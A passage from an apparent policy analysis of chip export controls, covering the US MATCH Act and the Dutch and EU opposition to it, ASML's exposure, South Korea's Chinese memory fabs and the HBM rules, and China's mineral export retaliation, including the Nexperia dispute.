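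The most important difference from the American rules is servicing. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk of the bill now before Congress, the Netherlands and Japan let their companies maintain machines in Chinese factories even if they can no longer sell those machines there. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not do this at advanced factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines, swap parts and prevent breakdowns, and advanced factories depend on that work every day.

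Analysts disagree about how much a ban on servicing would hurt China. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to be unusable within a year, but doubts this. Most of the engineers who service them in China are Chinese, and Chinese factories could hire them if their employers left. Parts would be a bigger problem. A DUV machine needs new lasers, for example, which come from Japan's Gigaphoton or from Cymer, an American firm that ASML owns. Beijing RSLaser might supply some of these, and unauthorized dealers already sell parts for many tools. Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so China might manage without Tokyo Electron. It has no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines, so Washington's dispute with the Netherlands is the more serious one.

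### The MATCH Act

The proposed MATCH Act would close these gaps. Members of both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on April 2. It contains two sets of restrictions.

One set of restrictions applies to all of China. Sellers would need licenses for the listed machines, and officials would refuse to grant them. The list must include every immersion DUV machine, as well as tools for etching at very low temperatures, depositing cobalt, and making the vertical connections in stacked chips. The restrictions cover both servicing and sales, but they exempt factories that foreign companies already own and run in China, such as the South Korean memory plants.

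The other set covers almost any equipment, but only at particular factories. These are Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and all plants connected to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, to Huawei, or to any Chinese toolmaker. Joint ventures and research partners of those companies also count. "Servicing" includes remote help, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practices.

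The bill would cover Dutch and Japanese goods on the same argument as the foreign direct product rule, and any amount of American content would be enough for a product to be covered. Its timetable would start the day it becomes law.

1. American diplomats immediately start asking the allies to adopt the two sets of restrictions. Within 60 days, officials list the machines and factories that the restrictions cover.
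2. By day 90, officials brief Congress on which countries have not acted and what incentives might persuade them.
3. By day 150, the United States applies the restrictions to its own companies and reports whether the allies have matched them. Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
4. If a country has not matched them, Washington claims authority over that country's machines and refuses permission to sell or service them where the restrictions apply. It can also do this indirectly, by controlling what happens to American components. Cymer's lasers would be an obvious target, since ASML cannot print anything without a light source.
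5. If the country later adopts matching rules, Washington may lift its own. It must bring them back within 60 days of finding that the country has materially weakened its rules.

An ally that complied and later stopped complying would trigger the American controls again. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension.

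The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on April 13. ChinaTalk considers the two versions identical in substance and different mainly in tone. They do cover nearly the same machines and companies, but some of their other differences could matter to an ally.

| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred method | Diplomacy, then American controls | The same, but the text calls an agreement with "positive incentives" the best path |
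| Before imposing controls on an ally | Officials list the countries that have not matched | Officials certify, for each country, that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would materially undermine US security |
| When Chinese production keeps a machine off the general list | China makes a comparable machine "in high volume" | Comparable Chinese machines can meet 75% of demand from China and the other restricted countries |
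| Expiry | After five years | None |

The Senate's certification gives a reluctant administration more room to delay, because it could say that talks were still making progress. However, the Senate version has no end date.

The House version was later weakened. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) describes a substitute that the sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, drafted within two weeks, after allies and American technology companies objected. It dropped many of the countrywide restrictions, including the one on low-temperature etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. Foreign companies would still need licenses to service equipment in the covered factories, but officials would no longer have to refuse them. The ban on selling immersion DUV machines anywhere in China survived, so the lobbying helped Tokyo Electron more than ASML, which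 is by far the largest supplier of those machines.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved the substitute on April 22 by 36 votes to 8. The bill's supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress passes every year and that often carries other legislation. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that lobbied for the idea, a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill contains a stronger version of the MATCH Act than the House committee approved.

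The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was stalled, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. At the end of November, Congress still expected to take up the defense bill in December. On December 4, The Munich Eye's *EU concerned over US legislation impacting chip industry* described the MATCH Act as still under consideration. The two chambers have to agree on a single text, so negotiators will decide whether to include the act and, if so, how strictly it should limit servicing.

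Much also depends on the president, who has been slow to tighten controls on China. Reuters presents the bill as Congress trying to act because the administration has held back. ChinaTalk suggests the bill might help the administration, since its negotiators could tell Beijing that Congress had left them no choice.

### What ASML could lose

Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. The company's third-quarter sales were a record €11.7 billion. At that rate, 20% would be about €2.3 billion a quarter, or €9.4 billion a year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, which is roughly in line with that annual figure.

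China accounts for a smaller share of ASML's revenue than it did. It provided between 26% and 36% over the previous three years, about €27 billion in all, according to the news site Digital Pakistan. That is about €9 billion a year, close to the current amount, so the share has fallen mostly because AI companies elsewhere are buying so much. Quarterly profit more than doubled in a year, to €5 billion. With demand this strong, ASML could probably sell some of its China-bound machines to other customers, but it could not replace the service income this way, because that depends on machines already in Chinese factories.

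ChinaTalk estimates that servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That can't be right for ASML, whose entire Chinese business accounts for a smaller share of its income. It is more plausible for Tokyo Electron, which made over 40% of its sales in China in the year to March 2024.

Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. That is nearly true of the bills as introduced, which would stop ASML from selling or servicing any immersion machine at a Chinese-owned factory. It overstates the effect of the House substitute, under which ASML could still sell simpler machines and apply for service licenses. Digital Pakistan reports that ASML's shares fell only about 2.6% after the bill appeared, which suggests investors thought that it was unlikely to pass in full or that the company could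 find other buyers.

### European resistance

The Dutch object to the bill partly over money, but mostly over who controls Dutch exports. According to a reader's summary on ChinaTalk, Sjoerdsma's letters to parliament oppose the bill's extraterritorial reach because countries should be responsible for their own export controls. The Tweede Kamer's record of written questions, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), shows that an MP asked about the bill eight days after it was introduced. A later set of Dutch government answers includes a question about whether a servicing ban could expose ASML to claims for breach of contract. It also mentions a newspaper report that restrictions on ASML had come up even during the Dutch king's visit to the United States.

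In June Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). He called it exceptional for a Dutch minister to take such concerns to Congress. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica the same month, so it was evidently willing to side with Washington on supply chains while refusing to let Congress set its export rules.

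The dispute sharpened in November. On the 18th, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. On the 26th, Sjoerdsma told MPs that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He also said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass.

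EU trade ministers discussed the US chip export control bill on November 30. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which summarizes POLITICO's reporting. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in publicizing disputes among allies, but European outlets describe the same support. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

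The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) describes Brussels as already preparing for a trade confrontation. Since 2023, the EU has had the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows tariffs and limits on procurement and services against a country that uses trade measures to force a policy change. Member states would have to agree to use it, which may be difficult. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said only that France was worried and would see what Congress decided.

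European governments have defied Washington before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that a repeat is unlikely. The pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, whereas ASML's Chinese sales matter mainly to ASML and its suppliers, and Washington has been negotiating over chipmaking tools for years. ASML also needs American parts, so a Dutch order to ignore the American rules might leave the company unable to build its machines.

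Japan's position is harder to judge because the public argument has been largely European. Tokyo Electron benefited when the House dropped the etching restriction, but a ban on servicing would still affect it, and Nikon would lose the right to sell immersion machines in China. Japan also has no equivalent of the EU to share the risk of a confrontation with Washington.

### Did the allies give in?

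The evidence of American pressure is strong for 2019. The Dutch government had approved the export of an EUV machine, American officials objected, and the approval lapsed. Nothing public suggests that the Dutch had discovered a danger in the meantime. Still, successive cabinets have kept EUV machines out of China for seven years, and few, if any, Dutch politicians appear to want to sell them there. It seems the Netherlands would now choose this policy even without American pressure.

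The evidence that American pressure led to the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 is more mixed. The timing suggests pressure, since both countries acted within months of the American rules and the talks in Washington. The United States made no public threat, but both governments had seen it use the foreign direct product rule against Huawei's suppliers.

Both countries also had their own reasons. In 2023, Dutch intelligence described China as the greatest threat to Dutch economic security, and that February ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken confidential data. Japan passed an economic security law in May 2022, five months before the American rules. The law did not restrict chipmaking tools, but it shows that Japan had its own worries about technology and supply chains.

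The controls also cost little. China provided about 14% of ASML's system sales in 2022 and a far larger share in the following years, as Chinese factories bought older machines and stocked up before each new restriction. Neither government had to accept a large loss, so it is hard to say that either went beyond its own aims. Washington's failure to get the limits it wanted on servicing is more informative, because it is difficult to explain if the two governments were simply doing as they were told.

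The pressure later eased. ChinaTalk notes that the second Trump administration stopped the yearly updates to the controls and even considered loosening some of them. If Beijing's reading were right, the allies would be expected to relax their own controls once American threats weakened, but so far neither has. The Netherlands put its rule on measuring equipment into force in April 2025, after the Biden officials who had pressed for it had left. At first sight, this favors the view that the two countries acted in their own interest.

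But some American pressure remained. If the Dutch dropped their controls, Washington could withdraw the December 2024 exemption and require its own licenses for ASML's machines. Keeping the controls may therefore be in the Dutch interest only because of what Washington would do otherwise.

The method of American pressure is no longer ambiguous in 2026, because the MATCH Act is an explicit threat with a 150-day deadline. The Dutch minister has told parliament that the restrictions go much too far, so if the Netherlands adopts a servicing ban within the 150 days, it will have given in to American pressure.

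FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defends the American pressure on the grounds that allied sales leave a gap in the controls. American companies gave up business in China on the assumption that the allies would do the same, and years of talks have closed only part of the difference between American and allied controls. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, goes further in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that without these machines and parts China cannot make its own chips, and probably won't be able to for years. That is too confident, given what Chinese toolmakers can already do in etching and deposition, though it may hold for advanced lithography.

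Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports Šefčovič's reply that the EU's controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". By leakage he seems to mean machines reaching China without the required license. The Americans have alleged this too, raising concerns in June that advanced ASML technology had reached China. The Dutch government's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), a ministry briefing for the minister, treats press reports of this as rumors. But the bill mainly targets business that Dutch and Japanese law permits, which even perfect enforcement of those laws would not stop.

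The Americans are right that there is a gap, and it is large in servicing. But their claim to fairness is weaker while the US government lets Nvidia sell China chips that it used to ban. A Dutch minister would struggle to explain to parliament why ASML must stop repairing old machines to keep China from making AI chips when China can buy American ones.

Two kinds of evidence would largely settle how much of the Dutch and Japanese policy is their own. The first is the record of the January 2023 talks, which would show whether either government had drafted controls before the Americans asked, and whether the Americans threatened to act alone. The second is what the two governments do if the MATCH Act fails and Washington promises to keep the exemptions whatever they decide. If they then chose to restrict servicing, it would be fair to conclude that they share the American aim and object only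 to the method. If they began approving sales that they now refuse, that would show the controls were mostly Washington's.

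## South Korea's exposure to both countries' rules

South Korean companies own chip factories in China, while Dutch and Japanese companies sell machines to factories there. Under a stricter American rule, ASML would lose customers, but Samsung or SK Hynix could be left with a plant that it cannot maintain. Washington can therefore pressure the Korean companies directly, without asking South Korea to pass a law.

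Samsung has a factory in Xi'an that makes NAND, memory that keeps data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM, faster memory that holds the data a processor is using, in Wuxi. In 2023 South Korea's presidential office said the country's chipmakers accounted for 60.5% of the world's memory production, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Semiconductor Lifeline*. China is the chipmakers' largest market, but the factories depend on American tools.

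### American permission for the factories in China

In October 2022, the United States restricted equipment for factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, that made DRAM below 18 nanometers or NAND with at least 128 layers of memory cells. Within days, the toolmaker KLA stopped some supplies and services to SK Hynix in China, according to KED Global, a Korean business news service.

On October 12, SK Hynix announced that it could keep receiving equipment for one year without further licenses. Baek (2022), in *US suspends export control of Samsung, SK in China for 1 year*, reports that BIS granted permission in a letter to the company, which attributed it to talks with the Commerce Department. Industry sources said Samsung got the same terms.

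In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the waivers with an open-ended authorization under Validated End-User, a 2007 program that lets suppliers ship approved goods to an approved factory without a license for each sale. Wuxi had been in the program since 2010 and Xi'an since 2013, but only for a limited set of goods. The new terms, in the Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023), allowed Xi'an to receive nearly everything under American jurisdiction that it needed to make NAND, and Wuxi nearly everything it needed for DRAM. They excluded EUV equipment, which makers of the most advanced DRAM use, and this limited how far SK Hynix could modernize Wuxi. Dalian had a separate entry under Intel's name, since Intel had agreed in 2020 to sell the factory to SK Hynix.

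The Trump administration announced on August 29, 2025 that it would withdraw all three authorizations. BIS objected in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. It intended to license whatever the Korean factories needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology.

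The withdrawal took effect on December 31. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that it would add 1,000 license applications a year, each taking about half an hour to complete. The wait for a decision is a bigger problem than the paperwork, because a factory sometimes needs a part within the week.

In September 2025, the Commerce Department proposed to Korean officials a "site license" that would cover a factory's needs for a year, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025). The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reports that Washington granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses before their old authorizations expired. These licenses limit quantities, but the companies do not have to apply for each shipment. *SK hynix faces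 dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix was still negotiating its permission for 2027 in early November 2026.

Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading their Chinese NAND plants despite the American policy against upgrades. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both companies are raising equipment spending at the plants through 2027. Samsung told Reuters that it was modernizing in close contact with Washington, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов*, 2026). The companies may be using non-American tools, or American officials may interpret "upgrade" more narrowly in private than they did in their announcement. Either way, Washington can change its position at the annual talks.

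### The Dalian application

SK Hynix also wanted American tools for an empty production hall at its second Dalian plant. Its California-based subsidiary, Solidigm, was planning two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, and SK Hynix argued that extra income from Dalian would help pay for them. On these terms, the American government would have had to accept new capacity in China, which it opposed, to get the new factories it wanted at home.

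Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). At first the officials seemed excited about the New York factories. But in late October Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, repeated that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand production. SK Hynix replied that it would only be filling an existing room. The Treasury would also have had to waive limits on investment in China, and was waiting for the Commerce Department.

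Solidigm dropped the New York plan on December 4, with the licenses neither granted nor formally refused. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that the New York governor's office blamed the Trump administration, while a source close to the decision said a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed. A company that expects a glut has less reason to build anywhere, but NAND prices kept rising until November, so the slowdown does not explain why two months of meetings had produced no license by then.

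Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, sees the case as part of a wider problem of Washington imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. China's state-run *Global Times* used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Its connection to the processor is much wider than ordinary memory's, so the processor spends less time waiting for data. The only large makers are South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. In late 2024 Huawei was buying HBM from these companies, most notably Samsung, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

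The American controls of December 2024 cover memory stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. This density is the data a stack can move per second divided by its area. A stack of HBM3, the type in many AI chips of 2023, moves about 819 gigabytes per second and takes up roughly 110 square millimeters, so its density is about 7.4. Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM and Semiconductor Equipment to China* reports that every stack then in production was over the limit.

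Above the limit, licensing depends on the buyer. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, American officials will normally refuse a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and normally approve one for a foreign company operating there. Under BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, suppliers from the United States and friendly countries, including South Korea, can make some shipments without a license if the stack scores below 3.3. Older types of HBM can meet that threshold, but HBM3 cannot.

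Samsung and SK Hynix make their high-bandwidth memory with American technology, so the foreign direct product rule brings it under US export controls. Those controls apply whether or not South Korea adopts its own.

South Korea's trade ministry played down the effect of the US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*, the ministry said that SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia and that Samsung's exports to China were lower-grade and a small share of its sales. The ministry also pointed out that the rule covers only separate HBM stacks. Once a stack is packaged with a processor, the controls on processors apply instead, and at the time those allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, an AI chip containing HBM3.

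Samsung had more to lose than that suggests. About 30% of its HBM sales in the first half of 2024 went to China, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce (2024). South Korea's chip exports to China then fell year on year by 22.5% in January 2025 and 31.8% in February, and Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* attributes the fall mainly to the HBM controls. The percentages imply a drop of about $3.5 billion over the two months, which seems far too large for a minor product line and is hard to reconcile with the ministry's account. But Chinese customers had probably stocked up before the rule, and ordinary memory was getting cheaper, so the controls may explain only a modest part of the drop.

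### What Seoul decided for itself

South Korea also has companies that make chipmaking tools, and here the government had a choice. In September 2024 American officials were pressing it to tighten its controls. According to TrendForce, the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, a state-funded research body, replied that the country could not align with American policy as fully as Japan and the Netherlands had because it relied too heavily on exports to China.

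When Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools that December, South Korea had no equipment controls as strict as America's. It therefore did not get the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan received, according to Asia Business Daily. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* described Singapore as being in the same position.

The Dutch had accepted an export control partly so that they could keep licensing ASML's machines themselves. South Korea declined to impose one, which left the United States to license the Korean tools that the rule covered. This may have suited South Korea, because American officials would refuse the sales and the Korean government could tell Beijing that it had restricted nothing.

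South Korea sided clearly with the United States on AI chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. The total is more than five times the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The companies were choosing the best product and might have bought the same chips if the government had been neutral, so the government's own order and its decisions to join Pax Silica and restrict the use of DeepSeek are better evidence of South Korea's position.

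South Korea has tried to keep more independence in models. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project gives public support to competing groups of Korean companies. Tran connects it with a growth fund of 100 trillion won, or roughly $70 billion, and names LG AI Research and Naver Cloud among the developers. The science ministry measures progress by a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. According to ministry figures cited by Brookings, the United States produced 59 such models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Epoch added four Korean models from the first half of 2026, the same pace as in 2025.

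Eight models is a lot for a country of 52 million people, but Brookings judges them weaker than the best American and Chinese ones. If the United States or China cut off access to its models, Korean hospitals and ministries could fall back on the Korean ones. They would still need chips to run them, and the government has chosen to buy those from Nvidia.

### Who made the choice?

Two explanations fit South Korea's behavior. Tran argues that the government used the country's importance to win exemptions, which let it put off choosing between its ally and its largest market. Or Washington may have made the choice for it by deciding what two Korean companies could buy and sell.

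In 2023, Choi Sang-mok, then the president's senior economic secretary, credited the authorization to the alliance and to joint work by the government and the companies, Asia Business Daily reported. He also thought the companies' share of world memory production had weighed heavily with the Americans, who had informed Seoul through a channel between the two countries' national security councils. But the government had an incentive to claim credit for good news. The site license is stronger evidence of bargaining, because the Commerce Department proposed it to Korean officials within weeks of announcing the withdrawal, and it was less burdensome than a thousand separate applications.

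But Washington treated TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that also has a factory in China, in much the same way, which makes Korean diplomacy look less important. Taiwanese companies, like Korean ones, received a one-year grace period in 2022, and TSMC's later authorization ended on the same day as the Korean companies'. South Korea seems to have benefited from a general policy for foreign-owned factories, which Washington probably set to avoid disrupting the world's chip supply.

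The change in terms also counts against the bargaining explanation. AI companies needed far more Korean memory in 2025 than in 2023, which should have strengthened Seoul's bargaining position. Instead, the United States replaced an indefinite permission with an annual one. In 2026, SK Hynix could not get its Dalian licenses even though it offered to invest $45 billion in the United States. However, that was a company's offer, and there is no public sign of how hard the Korean government pushed for the deal.

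Washington made the main decisions about the factories and HBM, and Korean bargaining softened how it carried them out. Seoul had more room to choose its own policy on tool exports, chip purchases and models. It used that room to avoid formally restricting China while tying its computing power to the United States.

Records of the 2022 and 2023 talks could change this assessment. Bargaining mattered more than it now appears to if Korean officials offered something specific in exchange for the authorization, such as limits on what the companies would make in China, or if US officials had planned to end the waivers until South Korea objected. It mattered less if the Commerce Department had already decided to give every foreign owner the same terms.

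The 2027 licenses will be another test of whether South Korea can bargain for exemptions. If it adopts equipment controls and SK Hynix then gets better terms than TSMC, that would suggest Seoul had bargaining power all along. If both companies get the same terms whatever their governments do, that would suggest Seoul could never have won the exemptions by bargaining.

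## Has Chinese retaliation changed any country's policy?

Chinese retaliation has partly reversed one Dutch decision about a chipmaker. In November 2025 the Dutch government suspended an order against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, after China had stopped Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting and carmakers had run short of parts. Japan has lost nearly all its Chinese supply of some minerals, but its prime minister has not taken back the remarks about Taiwan that started that dispute. No middle power is publicly known to have loosened its controls on AI chips or chipmaking tools to end Chinese retaliation. Some may have decided against new controls because they feared retaliation, but that is much harder to find out.

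### How Beijing applies pressure

Export licensing is China's most flexible method of retaliation. A Chinese company that wants to export a controlled mineral applies to the commerce ministry and says who will use it and for what. The ministry has 45 working days to decide and can ask for more information. It can therefore cut a country's supply by processing applications slowly, without announcing a ban, and speed up again when the dispute ends. Officials also learn from the applications which foreign factories depend on which minerals.

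China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium on July 3, 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules on lithography machines. Neither set of rules named a country. If Beijing meant to stop the allied controls, it failed. The Dutch and Japanese rules took effect on schedule, and the Dutch later extended theirs.

China imposed its 2025 rare earth controls in response to American measures, but they applied to all countries. In April, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs. In October, it announced controls on five more and for the first time claimed authority over foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article. A product could be covered if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value.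 China also planned to review case by case any license applications connected with advanced chips or with AI that had military potential. The October controls were in effect a Chinese version of the American foreign direct product rule, and China could have used them against ASML or Samsung.

After Xi Jinping and Trump met in South Korea, China paused the October controls for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the pause by two months, one day before it was due to end.

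| Date | What China restricted | Destination | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium (license needed) | All countries | In force |
| December 2023 | Some graphite (license needed) | All countries | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (ban); graphite (stricter checks) | United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027, except for military buyers |
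| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium (license needed) | All countries | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery materials, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths (license needed) | All countries | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| January 2026 | All goods with both civilian and military uses, if they could strengthen Japan's military (ban) | Japan | In force |

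China's December 2024 ban came a day after Washington announced a package of chip controls. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) presents the latest pause as a gesture of goodwill. A ban on exports to one country applies pressure more openly than slow licensing does, and it is harder to lift quietly.

Beijing can also blacklist a single company or stop exports from its Chinese plants, and it can issue warnings. In April 2025 the commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures against any country that made a trade deal with Washington at China's expense. Malaysia and Cambodia still signed such deals that October, though the warning may have affected what they agreed to.

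The clearest change in chip policy came in the United States. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended blacklist restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. In November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a deal in which China paused its October controls. An ally that had tightened its own rules at Washington's request could reasonably wonder whether Washington would also trade away the next US rule.

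### Nexperia

Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips, such as transistors, for cars, phones and solar panels. None of these chips runs AI models. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from an assembly plant in Dongguan, in southern China, a manager told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

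American export controls had threatened Nexperia for some time. In late 2023 its managers asked the Dutch economics ministry to help it win recognition as a Dutch chipmaker. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, resisted changes that would have shielded Nexperia from the new American restrictions. Washington put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025, according to Dutch court papers, American officials told the Dutch that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave before Nexperia could get an exemption.

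The Affiliates Rule brought Nexperia under the same restrictions as Wingtech on September 29, 2025. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order barred any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. It also let him block or reverse company decisions, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

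Karremans said he acted because Zhang had improperly moved money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, which meant Europe might lose Nexperia's production in an emergency. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. The timing makes it hard to believe that the American rule played no part, though Karremans could have had good reasons of his own to stop Zhang.

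Meanwhile, members of Nexperia's board had gone to the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam. In early October the court suspended Zhang and handed all but one of the company's shares to an administrator. Because the court acted independently of the minister, the Dutch government was later limited in what it could offer China.

In the same month, China barred Nexperia's Chinese sites from exporting. Carmakers must test a new chip before using it in a vehicle, so a shortage of a part worth a few cents can stop an assembly line. Manufacturers warned that they were running low on chips, and Honda shut a factory in Mexico, according to the Associated Press (2025).

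China relented before the Netherlands did, promising to let exports resume as part of its trade deal with the United States. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), Karremans welcomed the promise and said the Dutch would take their own steps where necessary. He suspended the order on November 19. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the Chinese measures as a show of goodwill.

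The suspension still looks like a concession to pressure, since China could have stopped the exports again. But the Dutch government gave up fairly little, because the court had already removed Zhang. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs* notes that the removal had reassured the government.

Beijing welcomed the suspension but also joined Wingtech in seeking to overturn the court's decision, as Saha (2025) reported in *Wingtech demands reinstated control of Nexperia*. On December 31 the Chinese commerce ministry told the Dutch to "immediately correct" their mistake, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. The Dutch government replied to such demands that it could not interfere with the court. In February 2026 the court kept Zhang suspended and ordered an investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation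 at Nexperia* cites signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions and stopped keeping to agreements with the Dutch ministry.

By then Nexperia had split in two. The Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in the autumn, so deliveries recovered only partly after China eased its ban. The Chinese side found local wafer suppliers and says it shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

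The dispute over Nexperia has hurt both Nexperia and its Chinese owner, Wingtech, financially. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell 94% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

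In July the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to encourage the companies to settle the dispute themselves, Wang (2026) reported in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*. The companies have not settled it. On November 11 the court confirmed that the officials it had put in charge of Nexperia could look for investors, and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million and intends to appeal. The officials argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several major countries.

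Beijing got the minister's order suspended but did not regain control of the company. Chip policy contributed to the dispute through the American blacklist, but AI did not. The dispute did not soften Dutch policy on ASML's machines, which required export licenses throughout.

### Japan

In 2010, China temporarily suspended rare earth exports to Japan after a clash in disputed waters. Japan has since tried to reduce its dependence on Chinese supplies, with mixed success.

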